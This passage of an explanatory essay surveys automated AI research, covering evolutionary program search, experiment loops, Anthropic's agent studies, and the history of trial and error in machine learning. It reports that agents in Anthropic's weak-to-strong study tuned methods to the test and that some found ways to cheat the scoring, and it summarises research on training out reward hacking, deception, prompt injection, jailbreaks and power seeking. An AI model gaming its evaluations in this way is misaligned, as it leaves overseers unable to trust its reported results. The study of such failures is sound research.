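The advice people gave the search affected its results more than how it chose parents. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and suggests using circles of different sizes, placing larger ones in the middle, and trying particular optimisation routines. All three runs with these hints reached ShinkaEvolve's published result, compared with one of three runs given only a bare description of the problem. The developers' advice therefore probably contributed to ShinkaEvolve's success with just 150 programs. The same hints made both simple methods perform slightly worse, perhaps because the developers had written the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

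Changing the problem itself brought a larger gain than search did. In one of the nine problems, each candidate is a function built from a few standard polynomials, and the aim is to minimize a certain quantity. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more polynomials and rescaled them to make the calculation more stable. With this human-devised change and the same $20, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. In the reverse test, they limited each circle's radius to 0.1 in a circle-packing problem, and all three methods found the same, worse packing.

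On problems like these, the search space limits how good the results can be, and a good language model can often get close to that limit without selection. But sampling without selection is not blind search, because every program comes from a model trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. A blind search would combine instructions at random. In AutoML-Zero's simplest task, only about one random program in 10 million was acceptable, so 2,000 random programs would almost certainly have included no acceptable ones.

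### Keeping only the best program

Selection helped more in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026). The method keeps only the best program so far. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it unless the edit scores lower. Beck and colleagues compared this with making the same number of edits to the original program.

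Keeping the best program was clearly better on circle packing. It reached a score of 2.635983, a record among published methods, after 14 rounds of 512 edits, in under five hours on eight GPUs. It also gave the best results on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which the goal is to find how small the overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement can be. Its result was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's on that problem.

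On the remaining problem, which concerns sets of whole numbers, advice about where to look again helped more than selection. Selection made no difference, and all the methods got stuck at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program considered only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and may extend into the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed that program and told a different model that good sets are sparse, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

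Beck and colleagues used open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are probably weaker proposers than the Gemini models in the earlier comparison. That may explain why selection mattered more. A model that rarely writes an excellent program at the first attempt has to reach one through a series of smaller improvements.

On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried more elaborate selection methods: keeping several good programs, adding random or unusual older ones, and running 64 separate populations. All of these made the results worse. This seems to conflict with ShinkaEvolve's tests, where progress soon stopped if the search always built on the best program. But ShinkaEvolve tested far fewer programs, and a batch of 64 or 512 edits has a better chance of containing one that escapes a dead end.

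The best rule also varies from problem to problem. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 ways of running a search on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline always edited the best program so far. No method was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods. Occasionally returning to a random older program helped in some cases and hurt in others.

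A problem from mobile networks gives stronger evidence that selection helps. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had a small Claude model write programs that divide radio capacity among services as their signals fade and recover. On their scale, a simple fixed rule scores 0% and a policy that always knows the true signal scores 100%. With 64 proposals per run, the best independently written programs averaged 16.3% on new data, and evolution from scratch averaged 32.1%. Adding the simple fixed rule as a starting program raised evolution's average to 51.0%, so one human program added about as much as selection did. An expert's handwritten rule scored 58.9%, and evolution improved it to 64.9%.

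In an easier version of the task, none of 144 programs written in one go beat a fixed division of capacity, while evolution found one that did. This comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because the prompts for evolving programs also included diagnostics, such as how often a service had missed its target.

### Hypotheses and predictions

Selection needs only scores, but the agents in experiment loops also state hypotheses and explain their results. If those hypotheses contain information about what will work, removing them should make the search worse. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested this on a genetics problem, finding the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to.

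Smith first built an agent that followed the scientific method. In each round it wrote a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changed the code, tested it, and compared the result with the prediction. If progress stopped, a separate agent suggested a new way to look at the problem. The resulting algorithm, which combined standard methods with some new ones, outperformed a leading tool for the task and ran 11 times faster.

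Smith then removed parts of the process in ten versions of the loop, with ten runs of each. The comparison was the best of 15 independent sessions, in which the same language model started afresh each time. Against sessions that used a prompt without the scientific steps, seven of the ten versions did no better. The three most informative cases were:

| Method | Average score after 15 attempts | Tokens per run | Best score on held-out DNA data |
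|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 7 million | 0.874 |
| Best of 15 independent sessions | 0.846 | About 15 million | 0.876 |
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 111 million | 0.877 |

In the minimal loop, the agent saw only the problem, how to test a program, the baseline and its last attempt. This loop did best on the score used to guide the search, but its advantage disappeared on data the search had not used. Adding the steps of the scientific method took a lot of resources and did not improve results on either measure. In the versions where the agent made predictions, the actual score fell within its predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. The agent was usually too optimistic, and its predictions did not improve with practice.

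Smith concludes that automated research is sampling, selection and remixing of what a model learned in training, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The results suggest that writing down hypotheses and carrying them from one attempt to the next did not help. They do not show that reasoning within an attempt was useless, because each "independent" attempt was an agent session of about a million tokens in which the agent could reason and test ideas. Smith also used one task and one model, GLM-4.7, and accepts that loops may prove more valuable on other problems.

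The results do show that an agent's stated reasons are poor evidence that its search is informed, because an agent can explain every change it makes and still be unable to predict which ones will work.

### Nine agents and an open research problem

The studies above mostly concern mathematics and algorithms. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents at Anthropic the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

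The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered,

(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and s its accuracy under the new method. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, chose its own experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. The models being trained were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

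The agents had much more working time than the two people, who used only known methods. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test, and some found ways to cheat. Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code.

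People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. One agent was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, for example, and another to give some training examples more weight. Without such directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. They made much less progress, but still reached almost three times the human score.

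To measure this loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in a family. The entropy is 3.2 bits when nine agents work in nine different families and zero when they all work in the same one. It fell quickly when the agents were not assigned directions.

Suppose, in the calculation with normal distributions, that a round's 100 changes are really ten ideas repeated ten times each. The best of ten draws is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so with a mean of −2 the best change in a typical round would do harm. About four rounds in five would bring no improvement, compared with one in ten if the 100 changes were independent.

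More detailed instructions did not help. In preliminary tests, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and analysis. Without that requirement, they ran small experiments before starting a full training run. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, because the ideas were heavily concentrated in a few directions and many failed in practice.

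### Reading the logs

Wen and colleagues also argue for agents over evolutionary search. An evolutionary search that uses only scores cannot distinguish a bad idea from a good idea badly carried out. If a new training method fails because the corrections to the network's weights become far too large, the search records a low score and may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log can see the cause, make the corrections smaller and try again.

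This would be a departure from blind search in Campbell's sense, because the agent uses the direction of its last error. But Wen and colleagues present the argument as a lesson from development work that they had not confirmed at full scale, and give no figures for it.

A log helps only if the model can work out from it what to change, and evidence from elsewhere on whether detailed feedback helps is mixed. In a version of Smith's loop without the scientific steps, the average best score was 0.861 when the agent saw detailed results for each test case and 0.823 when it saw only a summary score. In the version with all the steps, however, removing the details raised the score. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues found that showing the model the output of its previous program made the results worse.

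### The transfer to production

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example and combines the teacher's answer with the strong model's own answer. It then trains the strong model on the result and repeats the estimate.

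The improvement was half a point, small enough to be chance. The strong model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences in too simple a way. They also tested only one method, so the failure does not show that the others would fail too. But it fits the uneven results on code. The agents had found methods that suited particular models and datasets, and scores on those same models and datasets could not show how well the methods would work on others.

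Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. In the simple calculation, 10,000 draws instead of 100 raise the best result by only about 1.3 standard deviations. Running more experiments helps much more if each success becomes the basis for the next, but that requires an evaluator that can distinguish real successes from lucky or narrow ones. The experiment also doesn't show what many experiments could achieve without research taste, because people had chosen the directions and the agents already knew a great deal about machine learning.

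### Where the knowledge comes from

Most of these comparisons keep the language model and change the search around it. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, instead used Karpathy's autoresearch to compare language models with methods that propose changes without a language model's knowledge. They extracted 14 settings from the training code, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and gave each method three 24-hour runs on one GPU. All methods started from a loss of about 0.991 (lower is better).

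| Method | Information behind its proposals | Average best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | None | 0.9873 |
| Language model choosing the 14 settings | General knowledge and a record of earlier trials | 0.9904 |
| Statistical optimiser | Scores from earlier trials | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code freely | General knowledge and a record of earlier trials | 0.9770 |
| Another optimiser combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | General knowledge and the optimiser's own estimates | 0.9739 |

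The statistical optimiser had no built-in knowledge of neural networks. It learned from the scores which values tended to work, and it easily beat a language model with 27 billion parameters that chose values for the same settings. The language model did worse than random search because it made only small changes to the starting values. Two other methods based on the same model had access to every earlier failure, but they still ran out of memory in about half of their trials or more, much as random search did, compared with only 11% for the statistical optimiser.

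Knowledge from training was more useful when the model could edit the code itself, because it could then try changes beyond the 14 settings. In the combined method, the optimiser kept a running estimate of the most promising values, and in 30% of trials Claude saw this estimate and could propose something else. This method gave the best result in the study. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to such optimisers. Newer models may keep better track of earlier trials, but the experiment shows that knowing a subject and learning from a particular search are separate abilities.

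A weaker comparison suggests that general knowledge helps. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes AI agents designing networks to detect collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, the agents' best design scored 0.985, compared with 0.965 for the best of 50 random designs. But Li, who develops the tool, began counting only after the agents had run thousands of experiments, so some of their advantage may have come from those earlier runs.

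A language model's proposals can therefore be worse than random ones when the model has little relevant knowledge or ignores earlier results. Much of what it knows came from people's code and papers. Each search adds knowledge, but mostly as programs and notes in the prompt, which disappear when the search ends. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on the full logs of automated research, including the failures. Lehman and colleagues had already improved a small model by training it on edits that earlier searches had kept. Large-scale training of this kind could teach a model which changes work, using experiments that no person had run or read about.

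People also still decide most of what a search can find, as they did in Anthropic's study. Ferreira and colleagues extracted their 14 settings automatically, but from code that Karpathy had written, and they set the range for each one. Gideoni and colleagues note that developers or subject experts usually design the search space, the hints and the evaluation by hand. In their experiments, these made more difference than the rules for choosing which programs to keep.

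## Did human AI researchers understand what they found?

Automated research can only be a *return* to trial and error if human researchers had moved beyond it. If they mostly tried things and kept what worked, automation changes the scale of AI research more than its nature. Researchers introduced some of the field's most widely used methods with no explanation, or with one that later failed a test. They designed others to fix a problem they had already diagnosed.

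### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a leading AI conference that "machine learning has become alchemy", in a speech he wrote with Ben Recht (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that the charge was about the field's growing reliance on tricks that worked well in practice but were very poorly understood. It adds that alchemists also made useful discoveries. In a news article reprinted by MindBlog (2018), François Chollet, also at Google, gave the example of the learning rate, which controls how much an algorithm corrects itself after each mistake. Researchers adopt favorite ways of setting it without knowing why one works better than another.

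Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventing new methods and understanding them both matter, and that inventions have almost always come before their theory. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had done harm before, when researchers neglected neural networks for over ten years despite good results.

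LeCun's reply mostly defends trial and error rather than denying that AI research relies on it. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that AI has advanced largely by "alchemical" experimentation, but contrasts it with traditional sciences, where reliable technology typically grows out of theory. LeCun's examples suggest that this contrast is weaker than Nguyen claims.

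In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was teaching rather than a shortage of theory. He thought LeCun had probably become good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else, but the work looked like magic to newcomers. Rahimi wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let people pass on what they had learned. In this view, an experienced researcher's guesses are far from blind, but much of the knowledge behind them is in one person's head. *Google AI Expert*, another news report, lists remedies that Rahimi and colleagues proposed in 2018, such as deleting an algorithm's parts one at a time to see which ones it needs to work, though this doesn't show why it needs them.

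### "Divine benevolence"

The plainest admission of ignorance came from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A transformer alternates attention with small feed-forward networks that process each position in the text separately. The standard version multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W₁, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second grid W₂. Shazeer, then at Google, tried versions with a gate, in which the network computes two products of the input and multiplies them together entry by entry. One of them, SwiGLU, is

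(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂,

where ⊗ is the entry-by-entry multiplication and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^−z), the function from Google's automated search. The gate needs a third grid of weights, so Shazeer cut the width of the layer from 3,072 to 2,048. Both versions then have about 4.7 million weights per layer (2 × 768 × 3,072 = 3 × 768 × 2,048).

| Feed-forward layer | Log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) |
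|---|---|
| Standard | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate without Swish or any similar function | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |
| GEGLU, a gate with a function similar to Swish | 1.633 |

In shorter runs, repeating the same training changed the score by about 0.01 at most, so the gain from gating is well beyond chance. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and joked, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Nobody has since supplied an explanation that the field accepts. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SwiGLU had become the most widely used variant in recent language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for its success as poorly understood.

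Shazeer's method resembles a small automated search, in that he took a formula, substituted several known functions and tested each one. But it was not blind, because gates had helped neural networks since the 1990s, and other researchers had already put this kind of gate into networks that process text. Swish gave no improvement on its own, while multiplication without Swish gave most of the improvement, so the multiplication probably matters more than the choice of function.

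The finding also held in a later test. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compares many published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase. GEGLU lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated evolutionary search, had a final loss of 1.890, worse than the unmodified design, although it used about 13% less computation. The comparison was not entirely independent, since Shazeer was on the team.

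### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization in 2015, did offer an explanation for why it worked. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each artificial neuron, the method takes the values across the batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Networks train much faster with it. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn.

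In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the layers' inputs. After each normalization they added random noise, whose average and spread changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

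They then tried a broader definition of the shift, which measures how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated. By this measure, normalized networks often had more shift than ordinary ones. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) also criticizes the original account for defining the shift too vaguely to be easily disproved.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so gradients stay reliable over longer distances and training can take larger steps. In their measurements, gradients were up to nearly 100 times as predictable with normalization. Three other ways of normalizing had a similar smoothing effect and worked about as well, even though they made the layers' inputs less stable.

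Ioffe and Szegedy therefore found a very useful method with the help of a doubtful theory. But their guess was informed, because researchers had known since the 1990s that normalizing a network's *inputs* speeds up training, and the two extended this practice to its inner layers.

### Designs that began with a diagnosis

Residual connections came from a puzzle about depth. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a 34-layer image network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on its own training images. This should not happen, because the deeper network could copy the shallower one and let its 16 extra layers pass their input through unchanged. He and colleagues concluded that gradient descent has trouble finding this solution, and they made it easy to find. Each block of layers computes a correction F(x), and the network adds the block's input back:

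output = x + F(x).

A block only has to learn F(x) = 0 to pass its input through unchanged. With the shortcut, the 34-layer network's error on new images fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed. Researchers still discuss exactly why the shortcut helps so much, but its inventors knew from their diagnosis what to change and which networks would benefit.

Attention has a similar history. In 2014, translation programs compressed each sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the list was too short to hold a long sentence. They let the program use every word of the original and calculate how much weight to give each. As they expected, translation quality then stayed high on long sentences.

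The transformer's designers used a short calculation to settle one detail of attention. The program compares two words by multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a sum over d entries has variance d, so with 64 entries a typical score is about 8. Scores that large would give nearly all the weight to a single word and make the gradients used in training tiny. The designers therefore divided each score by √d. But they chose how many attention operations to run in parallel by trying several numbers.

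### Predicting results before training

Scaling laws go further and predict a model's score. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. When data and training time do not limit performance, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights. A model ten times as large should therefore have a loss about 16% lower, since 10^−0.076 = 0.84. OpenAI later predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

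Researchers who can predict a model's loss from a scaling law are not searching blindly, at least when they decide how large a model to train. But a scaling law is a curve fitted to earlier results. It does not explain why the loss falls as it does, and it is little help in predicting how an untried design will perform.

The curve can also be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised that with ten times the computation, developers should make a model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2, and traced the difference partly to how the earlier experiments had adjusted the learning rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, on over four times as much text with the same computation. Chinchilla did better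 than Gopher on nearly every test.

### Aircraft engineers

This mixture of theory and trial is common in engineering. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, applied Donald Campbell's scheme of blind variation and selective retention to aircraft design in a 1990 book. *the blind man's knowing* (McCarty, 2003) recounts that Vincenti compared the research engineer to a blind man walking down an unfamiliar street with a cane. The man has a purpose but cannot see where the street leads. His search is blind only in the looser sense of the word, because what he learns from each tap affects his next step. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers use experiments to find out how far they can trust a theory in design.

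Vincenti's book includes the case of the Davis wing. *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet* (Benitez, 2026) describes how David Davis, a self-taught engineer, started from the shape of a falling drop of water and altered it until it gave good lift. Trained engineers saw no scientific reason why the wing should work. The first wind-tunnel results, in 1937, were so good that people suspected an error, but a second test the next year showed a 20% advantage over an ordinary wing. The manufacturer Consolidated used the wing on the B-24, and American factories built 18,482 of these planes.

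The explanation turned out to be laminar flow. Air moved over more of the wing in smooth layers, which reduced drag. Government researchers were studying this effect directly, with theory and better wind tunnels, and their work led to the wing of the P-51 fighter. Tests later showed that slight roughness at the front edge greatly increased the Davis wing's drag, so it probably lost part of its advantage in service. Only Consolidated's wartime aircraft used the design.

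### The wheel experiment

In both aviation and AI, it is hard to tell how much of the progress depended on understanding. Maxime Derex and three colleagues measured progress and understanding separately in an experiment with French students, published in 2019. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, for 12^4 = 20,736 possible arrangements. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights near the hub make it easier to spin, and an off-center balance can give it a faster start.

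The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try (maximum about 154) | 123.6 meters an hour | 145.7 meters an hour |
| Average score on the ten predictions | 4.60 | 4.47 |

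The wheels achieved about 70% of the possible improvement, but the students' understanding did not improve. In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student, and speed rose at about the same rate. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of wheels, and understood that factor better and the other one worse.

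Two later versions of the experiment complicate the result. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a replication in Lyon with a longer test, in which understanding did rise as the wheels improved. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains in Gothenburg and also graded the theories people wrote. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories correlated with faster wheels, though this does not show that the theories made the wheels faster. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people had practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

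The French students also did not search blindly. They favored sensible positions for the weights from the beginning, and Derex and colleagues thought this sped up the improvement.

The experiment is good evidence that a technology can improve without a matching growth in understanding, but much weaker evidence about how research works. The students had five tries each, a clear score after every one, and no way to question the person whose theory they inherited. They could move the weights but could not redesign the wheel, and Högberg and colleagues point out that a task with no room for invention cannot test it. The students' task is more like an experiment loop that tunes fixed settings. In Smith's genetics experiment, passing written hypotheses from one attempt to the next similarly did not help the agents.

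### What human research added to trial and error

People never stopped using trial and error, so automating it would not by itself return AI research to an earlier method. Human research had, at least sometimes, two things that blind search lacks.

Explanations can help people apply a method to new cases. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can copy a technique successfully without understanding it as long as conditions stay the same, but often need to know why it worked in order to adapt it. Kaiming He and colleagues designed residual connections for images, but their reasoning was about depth, and the transformer's designers used the same connections for text. Engineers who understood laminar flow could design other wings, while Davis's formula produced only his own. SwiGLU spread without an explanation, but people had to test it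 in each model to learn that it still worked.

Human AI research also has a community that reads explanations and tests them. Santurkar and colleagues could refute the usual account of batch normalization because its inventors had published a reason along with the method. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's advice in the same way, and critics in 2019 showed that architecture search had added little to random sampling. This checking can be slow. By the time Santurkar and colleagues ran their noise experiment, more than 6,000 papers had cited batch normalization, and most deep learning models used it by default.

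## Can people understand what automated research produces?

Karpathy (2026) opens the description of *autoresearch*, his experiment loop for a small language model, with a joke about where such projects may lead, written as if from the future. Swarms of AI agents do all AI research and claim to be on the 10,205th generation of the code. Nobody can check, because the code is a self-modifying program that has "grown beyond human comprehension". Some news reports quoted this as a description of the real project. In his announcement, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Karpathy calls autoresearch "part code, part sci-fi".

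In the real project, the agent can edit only one file. Karpathy chose this limit partly to keep the changes easy to review, and one person could read the 20 or so changes that helped in his two-day run. The imagined code is illegible in two ways, since nobody can read it or retrace its history. Real systems vary widely in both respects, and in how well people can explain why their results work and predict what comes next.

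### Reading: Lion and DiscoRL

Researchers at Google have used automated search to find two learning rules. One fits on a few lines and is much easier for people to read than the other, which consists of a neural network's weights.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They used regularized evolution, as in AutoML-Zero, but started from the standard optimizer, AdamW, rather than an empty program. Each test trained a very small model, usually in under 20 minutes, and the search took about 3,000 chip-days. A random search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

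The evolutionary search led to an optimizer called Lion. Let w be one of the network's weights, g its current gradient, and m its momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. At each training step, Lion computes

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

new w = w − η(sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g,

where η is the learning rate, λ controls how strongly the weight shrinks towards zero, and sign(c) is 1 if c is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the momentum is −0.04 and the new gradient is 0.5. Then c = −0.036 + 0.05 = 0.014, so (leaving out the shrinkage) the weight falls by η. It would fall by exactly the same amount if the gradient were ten times as large. The momentum only moves to −0.0346, so one unusual gradient can decide a step without erasing the longer record. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight and Lion stores one, which saves memory.

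The program the search produced was much less tidy. By line count, it had 21 statements, one of which subtracted a number from itself. Software traced which statements affected the output and removed the rest, leaving 12. The researchers then deleted two functions that made no difference to the results and a third whose output the next training step overwrote. Three other statements squared a number m, took the square root and divided m by the result. The researchers recognised that this only computes the sign of m, since m/√(m²) is either 1 or −1. They also merged two averaging steps into one, leaving six statements.

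The merger was approximate, so Lion is partly a human edit of the program that evolution found. With rounded constants, the old average keeps a weight of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, the figure used in Lion, but the constants in the raw program give 1.109 × 0.9, or about 0.998.

Chen, Liang and colleagues searched over programs partly because people can analyse a program more easily than a neural network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable, but points out that searching this way meant testing about 30,000 programs in a single run. Tests take even longer in reinforcement learning, where an agent usually has to act in a simulated environment.

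In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave up readability in their search for a reinforcement learning rule. People write conventional rules as equations. In DQN, for example, an agent predicts the future reward from each action, then moves its prediction towards the reward it has just received plus its prediction for the next situation. The new rule, DiscoRL, replaces the equation with a neural network that Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, calls a teacher. The teacher takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of its predictions have no assigned meaning, so the search can determine how they are used.

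The teacher starts with random weights. A large population of agents learns from it in different games, and gradient descent changes the teacher in the direction that would have raised the agents' scores. Because gradient descent guides the search, it is not blind, but the rule it produces is hard to read. The rule outperformed many human-designed ones, including in environments the search had not used, and it improved as Oh and colleagues added more training environments. The largest version used 103 environments and took 60 hours on 2,048 chip cores.

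Anyone can download that version's weights, but they are long lists of numbers, with no statements to simplify. By analysing what the rule does, Oh and colleagues found that the predictions without assigned meanings identify events some way ahead, such as a large reward or a time when the agent will be unsure which action to take. This explains what some of the predictions represent, but it does not yield an equation to improve by hand.

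People do understand the framework around the teacher. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) considers the search space, which people designed, to be the main conceptual advance. It is broad enough to contain new rules and smooth enough for gradient descent to find them, but it excludes radically different ideas of reinforcement learning. Lehman also observes that the rule came from a long series of small improvements rather than insight. There is therefore no inventor who can explain the reasoning behind it, as Rahimi wanted experienced researchers to do for their own work.

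### Explaining: what readable code leaves out

People can read Lion and still not know why it works. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise to each step, and that this noise helps a network do well on new examples. In one comparison that fits this account, an image model trained with Lion had a higher error on its training images than the same model trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but labelled more new images correctly (77.4% against 75.5%). After they added random noise to the finished weights, the Lion model had the lower error. But they did not vary the supposed cause on its own, which is how Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation for batch normalization.

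*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates. This is further evidence that using the sign helps, but it does not show why.

Readable code is easier to repair, even when people can't fully explain it. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the sudden jump between −1 and 1 in Lion's sign function can keep some models from settling on a good solution. A refined version of Lion uses a smooth curve instead. People could design this change because they could see which operation to replace.

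Engineers can read AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres, but the formula does not show why its four terms should have equal weight, or why it did better than other formulas that penalise an imbalance between processor and memory use. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 grids consists of explicit sums and products, so anyone with a computer can check that it uses only 48 multiplications, though this does not show whether 47 would be enough.

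Some of AlphaEvolve's programs are harder to understand. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes learning algorithms it found for games with hidden information. These algorithms use "non-intuitive mechanisms" and outperform the best earlier methods. Unlike random mutation, a language model can at least give a reason for each edit. But in Smith's genetics experiment, agents that gave reasons for their changes were poor at predicting the results.

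### Retracing: Anthropic's mini-papers

An automated search can log every trial, but recording reasons that people can trust is harder, because an agent can make them up after seeing the result. Anthropic addressed this problem in an August 2026 study. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models.

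| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
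| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

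For each failure, four agents surveyed the published methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with all five agents.

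The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed,

(s − b) / (1 − b),

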